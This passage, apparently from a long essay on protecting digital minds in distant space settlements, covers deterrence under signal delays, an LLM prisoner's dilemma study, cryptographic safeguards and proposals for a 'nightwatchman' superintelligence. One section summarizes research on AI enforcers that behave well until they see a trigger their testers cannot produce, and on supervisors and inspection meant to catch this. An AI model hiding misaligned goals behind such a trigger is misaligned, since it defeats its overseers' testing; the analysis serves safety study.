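Here b is the reward for cheating a cooperator, c the reward for mutual cooperation, a the reward when both cheat, and τ the most rounds an alarm can take to reach another location. With 100 locations and the usual rewards of 5, 3 and 1, the condition holds for delays of up to 28 rounds. For very large networks, the limit is about 29% of the game's length. If an alarm took a century to cross a region of space, the two sides would need about 340 years of business ahead of them. If the alarm takes as long as the game, a player always gains by cheating.

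Real agents may not calculate like this. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of language models played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma in which they could change their move every second. The researchers told the models about the delay and asked them only to maximise their own reward. With no delay, the models mostly feared quick retaliation and cooperated. At delays of five and ten seconds, they cheated each other much more. In one game, a model mistook its partner's late response for patience and cheated again.

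At delays of 15 and 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered. The temptation to cheat kept growing, so Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to slower cycles of retaliation. They had given both models an agreeable personality, and models with that personality soon resumed cooperating after being cheated. The experiment used only one personality and ten games per setting, so the recovery is weak evidence about how other players would behave. The rise in cheating at moderate delays is more believable because, in an earlier experiment they cite, human players also cooperated less when they reacted more slowly.

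### The victims of a broken promise

Deterrence works by making a breach unattractive, so it does nothing for the victims of a breach that happens anyway. A ruler may miscalculate, expect to escape detection or enjoy cruelty more than trade. Suppose that, among settlements near enough for the formula to hold, the threat of losing contact with home restrains 99 out of 100. In the hundredth, the tortured minds get no help while the news travels, and the penalty doesn't free them when it comes. Once home has cut off contact, it has no threat left to make, so the torturer has one less reason to stop.

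Telser's theory also concerns parties who can end the relationship, which a mind run as a subroutine cannot do. The mind's suffering affects the traders' decisions only if one of them cares about it. Home can care on the mind's behalf, but it can act only on conduct it can observe.

### Binding machines

Some technical protocols can prevent a forbidden act instead of punishing it. They all work inside the settlement, at the speed of its own communications, and they can let home observe some conduct.

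#### Agreement among faulty machines

Suppose several computers keep the register of minds and the text of the welfare floor, and some of them may be broken or under a criminal's control. Majority voting protects a stored file as long as everybody reads the same copies, but here a faulty computer can send different messages to different recipients. If computer C sends A an instruction to pause a mind and sends B an instruction to let it run, A and B will report conflicting instructions when they compare what they received, and neither can determine whether C or the other computer is faulty.

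Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 machines to reach agreement when f of them may behave in any way. With n machines, the group must be able to decide after hearing from n − f, because the f faulty ones may stay silent. But the silent machines might be working and just slow, in which case f of those that answered are faulty. The n − 2f working machines that answered must outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must be greater than 3f. A group of four can therefore tolerate one faulty machine, and a group of 100 can tolerate 33.

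Each decision takes several rounds of messages, so decisions slow down as the machines get farther apart. If the machines were spread across an area as wide as Neptune's orbit, a message would take about eight hours to cross it, and a decision that needed three rounds would take about a day.

The protocol guarantees that the honest machines hold the same record, but not that the record is true. If an operator registers a thousand suffering minds as weather software, all 100 machines will store the same false entry.

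#### Split keys

A settlement that wants nobody to be able to change the floor alone can lock the change behind a cryptographic key and divide the key among several holders. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If any two holders should be able to recover a secret number, the settlement draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but one point reveals nothing because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. Using a parabola instead requires three holders, and higher-degree curves require more. In practice, computers do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, like hours on a clock.

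If five of seven holders must agree, a settlement is safe from any four conspirators and can survive the loss of two shares. Over centuries, losses become the greater danger. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share in a century and nobody replaces lost shares, the chance that at least five remain after a thousand years is only about 5%. The holders can avoid this by regularly creating new shares of the same secret and destroying the old ones. This also defeats a thief who steals one share per century.

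Home could hold one of the shares. If changing the floor required home's consent, settlers near Proxima would have to wait at least eight and a half years for a reply, long enough for a panic or a fashion to pass. But they could not correct a bad rule if home had disappeared, so it is safer to let a larger number of local holders change the floor without home's consent.

#### Hardware that reports what it runs

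The third tool is hardware attestation, in which a chip proves to an inspector which program its computer has loaded.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures.
2. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software.
3. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the fingerprint.
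4. The inspector checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old, innocent answer. Local inspectors could request a new answer every hour and send the results home. Attestation could also help Earl, because a signed report from Andy's computers would identify the program they run, though it would arrive two million years late.

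The reports are reliable only if the key stays in the chip. Researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors, and a settlement's owners would have centuries of unsupervised access to their machines. Anyone who extracts a key can sign a false report, such as one that describes a torture chamber as a library. The settlers will eventually have to make new chips, and then the factory that puts in the keys will need as much supervision as the computers.

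### What lies outside the protocol

Physical force can defeat each of these tools, as in Schneier's example of the punch. Guards can force five key holders to hand over their shares, and soldiers can seize the building that contains the voting machines. Key holders are harder to coerce together if they are in different places, but cryptography can't protect them from force.

None of this binds an unregistered computer either. A power audit might find one, because computing uses energy and gives off heat, but a mind may need very little power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If inspectors could account for 99% of the output of a one-gigawatt power station, the missing 10 megawatts could still run half a million minds as efficient as a brain. A rule that power stations supply only registered machines would reduce the missing power, but a settler could still run an unregistered machine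 on a few solar panels.

The quality of a program's experience is even harder to verify. An attested fingerprint proves that a program is the one on the list, but not that its life is bearable. Even a well-chosen program may have a very different life depending on the inputs its operator gives it. An inspector would also have to see those inputs and be able to judge them.

### Cryptography that ages

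Attestation and proof that a message came from home usually depend on digital signatures. Most signatures are secure only if some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice, which is called a hardness assumption. Nobody has proved the hardness assumptions in common use, so people trust them because experts have tried and failed to break them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, in tests of AI models it had not released, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now in use online. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods and, according to the statement, "have always existed". The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. Both companies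 will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has disclosed which algorithms are affected or whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely.

This matters for a settlement because the flaw was there all along. If a ship had left a year earlier with the same algorithms, it would have carried the flaw, and no inspection would have caught it because nobody at home knew about it.

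The replacements have had weaknesses too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review but was not in use anywhere. An AI model found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

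In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two post-quantum standards in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found the attack impractical for now because it needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. But the group expects the attack to improve. It recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly. The US National Security Agency gave similar advice in December. It stressed that the ability to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength, and told organisations to deal with equipment they can't update, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

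Combining schemes helps a settlement if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being broken in any century. A single scheme then has a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years, while the chance that at least one of five survives is 88%. But a general method for solving hard problems would break them all at once.

Replacing a signature scheme from a distance is awkward, because settlers who can forge home's signature can also forge the message announcing a new scheme, or send their monitors a false order to relax the floor. Home therefore needs a second, independent way to prove that a message is genuine. A settler who discovers the weakness early could keep quiet and use it until a warning from home arrives.

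#### Security without a hardness assumption

Some schemes don't depend on any problem being hard for a computer to solve. In Shamir's method, a conspirator with too few shares lacks the information to find the secret, however fast his computer. Agreement among 3f + 1 machines can also work without signatures if each machine knows which of the others sent a message, for instance because separate cables connect them.

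A one-time tag does the same for messages from home. Before departure, home and the settlement share a long list of random number pairs, a and b. To authenticate a message, home treats it as a number m and attaches:

tag = a × m + b, with the result wrapped around at a large prime p

The settlement does the same calculation and compares the results. A forger who has seen one message and its tag knows one point on a line but not the line's slope. He has to guess the tag for a different message, and his chance of being right is one in p. If p is about 2^128, that is one in 3 × 10^38, and no mathematical discovery can improve his odds. Each pair takes 32 bytes and protects one message. Enough pairs for a message every minute for a thousand years would fit in 17 gigabytes. Longer messages need a slightly more complicated formula.

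| Scheme | What it protects | What it rests on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digital signature | Proof of origin that anyone can check | A mathematical problem staying hard | A discovery can break it |
| One-time tag | Proof of origin for those who hold the key | A secret list of random numbers | Anyone who can check a tag can forge one |
| One-time pad, which adds a random key to the message | Secrecy | A secret key as long as the message | The key runs out |
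| Shamir's split key | Control of a secret | Too few holders conspiring | Holders must keep renewing their shares |
| Agreement without signatures | A shared record | Fewer than a third of the machines being faulty | Many messages, over links that identify the sender |

One-time tags have a serious drawback when home doesn't trust the settlers, because a settler who gets the list can forge orders from home. Splitting the list among several holders makes this harder. Home also has to guard its own copy for as long as the settlement relies on it, since a thief on Earth could use it to send commands that every monitor near Proxima would accept as genuine.

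## Proposals to send an enforcing AI with every settlement

Keys and signed messages protect a settlement only if somebody there will act on them and can overcome settlers who resist. A few writers propose giving that job to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and sending a copy of it with every ship.

### Stone's six requirements

Stone's essay of 2025 ends with a list of what a system of government would need in order to protect a whole galaxy, both from disasters that spread and from astronomical suffering:

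1. It spreads ahead of the settlers, or at least with them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to such a disaster or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead there.
5. It has the power to stop anyone who tries.
6. It can find emerging alien civilisations and work with them or become part of them.

Stone remarks that a system that knows every danger, sees all relevant activity and can stop anybody comes close to a description of God, and admits that the idea looks authoritarian. Stone also makes the more alarming suggestion that the system might have a back door that permits a galaxy-ending disaster if it ever fails to prevent astronomical suffering, on the view that an end to everything could be better than endless torment. But anyone who learned to open the back door could destroy the galaxy.

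A welfare floor does not need perfect enforcement, because an enforcer that stopped 99% of torture would still be well worth having. The requirement to know every danger is harder to relax. Physicists might one day identify every way to destroy a galaxy, but each new kind of mind that somebody designs can be hurt in new ways.

### The nightwatchman

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040 Plan A* in July 2026. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict it. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A supplement on space treats the resources of other star systems as property to share out. One sentence in it, which Forethought quotes, suggests that every probe might have to carry a "nightwatchman ASI" to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The scenario also forbids slavery and torture, but that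 sentence doesn't mention either.

In August 2026 Forethought expanded the sentence into a full proposal and added preventing suffering to the nightwatchman's duties. The term "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" enforces contracts, protects property, defends its people and does nothing else.

Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a copy of the nightwatchman. Forethought considers this slightly stricter than necessary, because very slow ships and ships without self-replicating machinery pose no threat to the rest of the galaxy. Such ships may pose no risk of conquest, but a slow ship with one good computer can still carry as many victims as the computer can run. To uphold a welfare floor, the rule would have to cover every ship able to run minds. The nightwatchman must also travel with the settlers or ahead of them, since settlers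 with a head start might outrun or overpower one that came later.

After arrival, the nightwatchman would stay stronger than everyone else in the system combined. It would watch heavy industry and any new superintelligence, and make sure that each new superintelligence either shared its aims or couldn't interfere with it. Every ship leaving for another star would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so the safeguard would spread as fast as the settlers did.

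The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusted, would also audit how the settlers used computers and other resources. Audits for illegal launches could be limited to power stations and large factories, because accelerating one kilogram to 99% of light speed takes at least 5.5 × 10^17 joules, enough to run a mind as efficient as a human brain for about 870 million years. Audits for torture would be more intrusive, because they would have to cover machines small enough to fit in a cupboard.

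The universal code would be short: respect property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. Settlers could govern themselves in every other way. They could ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with other star systems, and it might collect taxes for projects that benefit everybody. Legitimate authorities could send it updates, such as a prohibition that people had voted for or a warning about a newly discovered way to destroy the universe.

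A nightwatchman that prevents only astronomical suffering would allow a lot of suffering on a smaller scale. One common definition of astronomical suffering is vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. A whole star system could reach that quickly. One reader of Stone's essay imagined habitats around a single star with ten billion times Earth's living space, filled with wild animals, and calculated that one year there could contain more suffering than a billion years of animal life on Earth. But an operator who tortured a thousand minds for a century would stay far below the limit, so the nightwatchman would have no reason to act. The scenario's ban on torture is more like a welfare floor, and enforcing it would require much closer surveillance.

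### How the enforcer could judge new cases

Even a short code needs interpreting. Settlers may create minds that feel pain without being bothered by it, or minds that share a single memory, and somebody will have to decide whether the code protects them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, describes institutions that could keep applying an old goal to new cases. It predates the nightwatchman proposal, but its methods would suit a nightwatchman.

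The institution would store a mind that thoroughly understood the goal, perhaps after long conversations with the founders about borderline cases. A hard case would then go through these steps:

1. The institution starts several fresh copies of the stored mind, none of which has had any chance to drift.
2. It gives each copy a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order.
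3. Some of the copies advise on what the others should hear.
4. The copies compare their conclusions and discuss the right decision.
5. The enforcers that do the daily work carry out the decision.

Those daily enforcers can't start afresh every morning, because they have to know the settlement. Finnveden and colleagues would place them under supervisors that know less about the work and so have had less opportunity to drift. For example, an engineer might spend years on a problem while copies of it that had spent much less time on the problem approved each new design. Such a supervisor couldn't tell whether every decision was right, but it might recognise a catastrophic one. It could also monitor selected parts of the engineer's internal activity and notice a change in the engineer's goals without hearing the argument that caused it.

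An enforcer that had already turned against the code could try to behave well until it saw a signal that its testers were unable to produce. One such signal is the solution to a mathematical problem that is too hard for the testers to solve but whose solution the enforcer could easily check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an enforcer closely whenever it meets an input that no test could have included, and inspecting its internal workings for signs of such a plan. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the necessary resources could eventually build AIs whose workings can be inspected well enough for this.

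Majority voting can correct for drift that is effectively random. Suppose several enforcers have slightly different histories, and each has an independent 10% chance of having drifted far enough to misjudge a case. A majority of five misjudges it about 0.9% of the time, and a majority of 15 about once in 30,000 cases. But if a clever bad argument persuades 60% of such minds, adding voters makes things worse. The argument wins a majority 79% of the time with 15 enforcers and 98% of the time with 101.

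#### Why home cannot be the supreme court

Finnveden and colleagues would prefer one central body to interpret a complicated goal, because separate interpreters might slowly come to hold different values and even fight over them. The central body could spend a great deal of effort on each question, and everybody could follow the same answer. The other enforcers wouldn't need to understand the goal perfectly. They would only have to predict the central body's decisions fairly well, want to follow them, and ask when unsure.

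Light speed limits this arrangement, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. An enforcer that sent a question to someone 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer. Every settlement therefore needs its own judges. They could begin as identical copies, but judges at different stars would see different evidence and might decide the same question differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving all the copies a fixed procedure for settling such differences if the copies later meet.

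Settlements could still use home as a slow court of appeal. A local judge would make a temporary ruling, stop the disputed activity if waiting did little harm, and send the case home. The final decision would then guide the settlement in every similar case.

### Certifying one mind instead of many

If each settlement had a nightwatchman, the home civilization would not need to certify every mind that might ever live there. It could instead spend centuries on the nightwatchman's design. The settlers could then learn, copy themselves and rewrite their own code, provided that the nightwatchman stayed loyal and remained more powerful than they were.

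The runtime monitors in aircraft save work in a similar way, but engineers can trust them because the monitor and the fallback are simpler than the system they guard. A nightwatchman would have to be more complex than the systems it guards, because it would have to outthink every other mind in its star system. In a comment on Stone's essay that Forethought quotes, Avi Parrack suggests that the enforcer could be a collection of narrow programs, or a mixture of such programs and provably safe intelligent minds. Narrow programs would be easier to verify but probably also easier for clever settlers to get around.

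The settlement could also limit the intelligence of its inhabitants. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AIs of roughly human ability could run a very stable institution if it was already dominant and could ban anything more capable. Such AIs would be much easier for the home system to certify. But the settlement could never build better minds, or could build them only in small steps that several existing minds could check together.

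Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future should be far below one. Suppose there are ten billion settlements and a fatal flaw in the shared design would make all of them fail. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, home would have to put the chance of such a flaw at no more than one in a trillion. No proof could justify that much confidence, because the chance that one of its assumptions is wrong is almost certainly higher.

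Home should perhaps ask instead whether a settlement would be better off with a nightwatchman than without one. Suppose that 1% of unguarded settlements become cruel each century and half of the cruel ones recover in the next, so about 2% are cruel at any time. Suppose also that a sound nightwatchman prevents all cruelty, while a flawed one makes its settlement cruel forever because nobody can overthrow it. Sending nightwatchmen then reduces the expected share of cruel settlements only if the chance that a nightwatchman is flawed is below about 2%. If only a tenth of cruel settlements recover each century, the threshold rises to about 9%. A nightwatchman must therefore be more trustworthy where settlers are better at reforming their own societies, because a flawed one would prevent them from doing so.

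Forethought says that nobody should trust any present government with such power, because tools for catching terrorists can also catch dissidents. Its support depends on AI systems that can be proved to enforce only the narrow code. It thinks such systems will probably be possible eventually, but it would probably oppose its own proposal if they weren't.

#### One design or several

The trade-off between one shared design and several depends on whether home gives each settlement just one of the designs or several. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, independently of the others.

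| Arrangement | Chance that at least one settlement fails | Expected share of settlements that fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same design everywhere | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the settlements | 9.6% | 1% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Three designs in every settlement, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Spreading ten designs across the settlements makes at least one failure almost ten times as likely, but some settlements would almost certainly escape failure. Putting three designs in every settlement does better on the first two measures. However, the three might share mistakes, as separately written programs often do. Each nightwatchman would also have to remain too weak to defeat the other two, which is difficult to ensure for a million years among minds that can improve themselves.

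### A bad code with a perfect enforcer

A nightwatchman that enforced its code perfectly would also enforce any mistakes in it. Forethought calls the proposal a "lock-in event" and is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. The code could block moral and social progress by forbidding too much, or leave loopholes by forbidding too little. Forethought argues that a short code would still fix much less, and leave settlers far freer, than alternatives such as filling the universe with identical happy matter or letting one wise AI make every important decision in each star system.

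Even a short code contains terms that are hard to define. The supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A* acknowledges that a superintelligence might need to think hard about what counts as torture or slavery, and it lists the definition of a negative experience among the open questions. One commenter on the plan asked why AIs able to answer that couldn't also solve the rest of moral philosophy. The project replied that they might, and that handing such problems to them is basically the right approach, but added that making AIs that good at philosophy may be very hard and may not happen by default.

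A wrong definition could leave some minds unprotected and even prevent their rescue, because the code also protects property. If the code classed a suffering mind as ordinary software, it would be somebody's property, and the nightwatchman would have to stop a neighbour who broke in to rescue it. Before departure, home should at least make the ban on suffering override property rights and let the nightwatchman treat doubtful cases as minds.

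Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* also worried about communities that use AI to keep their members faithful to a creed forever. Rules against torture wouldn't prevent this, and one commenter thought brainwashing was harder to define than torture. Another possible rule is a right to leave. In a settlement with a nightwatchman, a digital mind could in principle leave by radio, as a file sent to another community that had agreed to run it. The nightwatchman would have to guard the transmitter and make sure that every mind knew about it and that no copy stayed behind against the mind's will. Even with this right, someone raised to dread the outside world might never ask to leave.

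### Surveillance and self-rule

Forethought expects fairly extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial facility, and accepts that this would make the future worse for people who value privacy or independence. It suggests several ways to limit the damage. The strictest monitoring could apply only to the worst dangers, so that a few people might evade galactic taxes but nobody could trigger vacuum decay. Designers could also build inspection systems that reveal only whether somebody has broken the code. For example, an auditor program might read everything in a computer and report only "allowed" or "forbidden".

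That would hide a mind's secrets from its neighbours, but the auditor would still have to look inside the mind to judge whether it was suffering. Few human police forces have had so much access to anyone's private life. Random spot checks would be less intrusive, but they are much more likely to catch long torment than short. If an auditor checks each mind at random times, once every 100 hours on average, a torment that lasts one hour has a 99% chance of going unnoticed, while one that lasts 1,000 hours has a chance of about one in 22,000.

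Cost is a weaker objection than privacy. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that even a human-level AI watching each person all the time would use only a small share of a rich future economy, because they expect AIs to far outnumber humans. Watching digital minds would take a larger share, since a watcher as complex as the mind it watched would double the computing needed. The watchers could also be minds, in which case the welfare floor should protect them too, and guarding one small settlement for a million years might be an awful life.

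Forethought's last concession is that the nightwatchmen could be temporary. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. A disaster in one could then no longer reach the others, so the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction would be lived under surveillance.

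Forethought admits that switching the nightwatchmen off would leave suffering unprevented. The welfare floor would disappear just as the period containing most lives began. The disasters that a temporary nightwatchman guards against may not be possible. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay at about 25%. Cruelty is certainly possible, so a sender who cares mainly about suffering has less reason to switch the nightwatchmen off.

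### Updates after departure

If the nightwatchmen accept updates, a bad code can be repaired from home. Stone imagines corrections spreading outwards at the speed of light, like a software update. Forethought doesn't expect the nightwatchmen to need many warnings about new ways to destroy the universe, since scientists should have found most of them before the ships left. Moral discoveries are harder to make in advance, and without updates the nightwatchmen could go on ignoring any made after departure.

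Updates also give an attacker a way to control every nightwatchman that accepts them, either by forging messages from home or by seizing power there and using the real keys. One reader of Stone's essay therefore preferred identical enforcers with values that nobody could alter, even in response to new evidence. That would make hijacking much harder, but it would also make any mistake in the original design of those values permanent.

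Home could make protections easier to add than to remove. A single message might be enough to protect another type of mind, while removing a protection might require agreement between home, local judges and a restored copy of the original nightwatchman. This would help against an attacker who wanted to permit cruelty, but not against one who used a false protection as a pretext for pausing opponents.

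The balance between correcting mistakes and risking capture also changes with time. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that the original code contains a serious mistake that home would later correct, and a 1% chance each century that somebody captures the source of updates. After about 3,600 years, the cumulative chance of capture would also reach 30%. Most mistakes would probably be fixed in the early centuries, while the danger of capture would keep accumulating. Home could therefore start with a code that is easy to update and gradually make it harder to change.

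Democratic updates would be slow. If home consults every settlement within R light-years, the process takes 3R years, because the question, the votes and the result must each travel between home and the farthest settlement. That is about 13 years if the farthest settlement is at Proxima and 150 years if it is 50 light-years away. Nearby settlements would enforce the new rule for decades while distant ones still enforced the old one. Digital voters could also multiply during the campaign. A group that doubled its numbers every ten years would have 32 times as many votes after 50 years. Forethought leaves open who should vote and how.

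The same expansion of the universe that would let the nightwatchmen retire will eventually stop updates from reaching the most distant settlements. The code of the nightwatchmen there would then stay as the last update left it.

### Waiting, testing and staying home

All of this would be easier to settle before anyone left. Forethought suggests delaying departure until technology is close to its limits and people have thought carefully about the code, so that the designers know what the nightwatchmen must guard against. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also supports delaying decisions about how to govern space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

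Humanity would lose little on a cosmic scale by postponing settlement, since ten thousand years is less than a millionth of the universe's present age. The home civilisation would have to stop every unauthorised launch in the meantime, but it could do so from within the same solar system, where signals between planets take hours at most. The difficulty is political, because a country or company that left early might gain an enormous advantage, and everyone else would know it. Stone thinks people may have to actively prevent interstellar missions, because one could leave before anybody has built a superintelligence they can trust.

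People could use the delay for trials. One reader of the nightwatchman proposal suggested increasing everybody's resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong and then doing it again. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much, so people could take about 13 such steps before anyone needed another star. Trials near home would reveal many faults in a nightwatchman while people could still switch it off. They would be less useful for finding faults that take a million years to appear or that occur only when nobody is close enough to help.

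The first trial of an enforcing AI could be on Earth. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an AI treaty between the United States and China centred on a superintelligent nightwatchman. It assumes that developers have largely learned to train AIs they can trust, which the interstellar version also requires. A few centuries of good behaviour on Earth would be useful evidence, although a failure there could be as hard to reverse as one in another star system.

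The supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A* suggests another kind of staging, which would distribute a tenth of the resources in space immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. If the first settlements turned out badly, most of the universe would still be unclaimed, and people at home could change the rules for the rest.

Stone has also suggested sending out only machines that collect resources and bring them back. People could then expand in virtual worlds around the Sun, where everyone would remain close enough to govern. If the machines have no minds, this plan creates no distant victims for a nightwatchman to protect. The senders would still have to make sure that nobody reprogrammed the machines to build a settlement.

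Bringing the resources home would be slow. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the energy in its mass, and accelerating the hydrogen to a tenth of light speed takes about 0.5%, so fast transport would use up most of the energy the cargo could supply. Transport at 1% of light speed would take a hundredth of the energy, but a cargo from Proxima would take 425 years to arrive. Everyone would also live around one star, where a single local disaster could kill them all.

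Stone's other alternatives do place minds in distant star systems, but with less government. One would send a machine that only builds a fixed set of virtual worlds from blueprints. This needs no superintelligence but relies entirely on the blueprints being right. Another would have inhabited systems watch each other and raise the alarm when one behaved badly. Stone thinks this could stop suffering from lasting for millennia, at the risk of starting wars. It would work only if neighbours could see what was happening inside one another's computers and were strong enough to intervene.

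## What experiments with isolated crews and self-governing groups show

Any plan to put monitors, courts or enforcers in a settlement assumes that a group far from help can govern itself. No experiment has tested a delay close to an interstellar one. But space agencies have isolated crews and delayed their messages, and social scientists have watched small groups of people, and recently of AI agents, make rules and punish those who break them.

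### Crews that wait for an answer

In a NASA review, *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025) found 15 spaceflight studies that varied the communication delay and reported its effects. Only one took place in space, and Kintz and Palinkas (2016) describe its design in *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*. Three astronauts and 18 support staff on the ground did ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay each way on all voice, text and video. The delayed tasks included routine cleaning, maintaining spacesuits and replacing broken research equipment. Afterwards everyone rated the team's performance and communication, and the astronauts also rated the crew's mood.

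With the delay, participants reported stress, frustration, worse communication and lower crew well-being. The study collected only 37 completed questionnaires, and the astronauts thought it had included too few delayed tasks and wanted harder ones, such as emergencies.

A simulated Mars mission in Moscow suggests that a 40-minute delay is not much worse for a crew than a 50-second one. Kanas, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission*, studied six men in a sealed mock spacecraft and 18 people in a mock mission control. For ten weeks the controllers planned the work and spoke with the crew in real time. For the last five, the crew planned its own work and communicated with a 40-minute delay. The crew's mood improved and its performance stayed about the same. The controllers became more anxious and less sure what their job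 was. Kanas, Saylor and colleagues (2010), in *High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments*, report similar results from pilot studies in three settings, where crews were also more creative when they planned their own work.

Karasinski and colleagues point out that the Moscow crew gained autonomy and a communication delay at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. The autonomous period also came last, when the men were about to go home. Still, the two results are consistent if people mind a delay mostly when they need someone else's answer before they can continue working.

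Preparation also seems to help. In one set of simulations in the review, crews trained in protocols for delayed conversation rated their dealings with the ground as highly on delayed days as on normal ones, while untrained crews rated them much lower on delayed days. In a laboratory study, delay made teams slower to repair faults, though teams without a delay may have been more likely to make the wrong repair. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to learn stitching from a remote instructor with either almost no delay or a four-second delay. The delayed group took longer but stitched equally well.

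The longest simulation, the main Mars-500 mission, kept six men in the Moscow facility for 520 days, with delayed communication from day 54 to day 470. For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) gave the crew weekly questionnaires. The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another, and two of the men accounted for 85% of these conflicts. The study had no comparison crew without a delay, so the delay may not have caused the conflicts.

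Four of the six crew members showed disturbed behaviour, distress or both. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Before the mission, he had also scored lowest on a test of how much people shade their answers to make a good impression, so Basner and colleagues warn that others may have felt worse than they admitted. Welfare reports from a settlement could mislead people at home in the same way.

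### Crews that stop reporting their problems

Isolated crews also tend to tell mission control less as time passes. In *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) followed three women and three men through SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated Moon mission. The crew could telephone mission control during the first and last ten days. In between, messages took five minutes each way. The crew and controllers held 320 telephone conversations in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in total, and 34 in the last ten, lasting 77 minutes in total. The crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to fewer than 120 a week by the end, and the crew mentioned problems and requests in them less often.

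The same research institute had seen this in Mars-500. That crew told mission control less about its needs and made more decisions alone, which sometimes left the controllers unable to give useful advice. The researchers call this "detachment". Some of the decline in communication is surely harmless, since a crew that has learned its job has fewer questions. But crews in one of NASA's simulators ignored messages that were outdated or irrelevant to their work, and controllers in some of the studies complained that delay made it harder to assert themselves.

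The experience of these crews suggests that settlers may become less willing to send home candid daily records long before anybody has something to hide. It would be better to have local monitors compile and transmit the records automatically.

NASA's latest Mars simulation, CHAPEA Mission 2, ended on 31 October 2026. Four volunteers spent 378 days in a windowless habitat in Houston without real-time calls to family or friends (Loggins, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, 2026). Messages took up to 22 minutes each way (Jspace News, *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends*, 2026). Around the midpoint, the crew also lost all outside contact for two weeks, with no email or guidance, according to a NASA podcast.

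NASA has yet to publish its measurements, so only impressions are available so far. Whitt (2026) reported in *Crew emerges from Mars habitat simulation after yearlong test* that the crew thought psychological strain would be a bigger challenge on Mars than repairs, and that they mentioned the unusual quiet and the shortage of personal time. The medical officer, Ellen Ellis, concluded that a Mars crew needs "a highly integrated ground team", which no settlement near Proxima could have. The measurements from the communications blackout will be the most useful here, since a settler waiting eight and a half years for a reply is in much the same position as a crew with no contact at all.

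Even so, the longest delay in CHAPEA was about a hundred-thousandth of the delay to Proxima, and the whole of Mars-500 lasted a third of the time a message would take to get there. The participants were also healthy volunteers who knew when they would be released and could quit. In an earlier simulation in Moscow, one man left on day 63, probably because of a quarrel at a New Year's party. Settlers in another star system can't leave, and nobody will have selected their descendants. None of these crews held power over someone who couldn't object, either. The experiments support the claim that a small, capable group can keep working without timely advice, but they give hardly any evidence about whether it would stay humane.

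### People who choose their own punishments

Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Economists tested this idea with common-pool resources, such as fisheries and pastures, where what one person takes is no longer available to others. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) challenged the assumption that people can't make believable promises about such resources without an outside enforcer.

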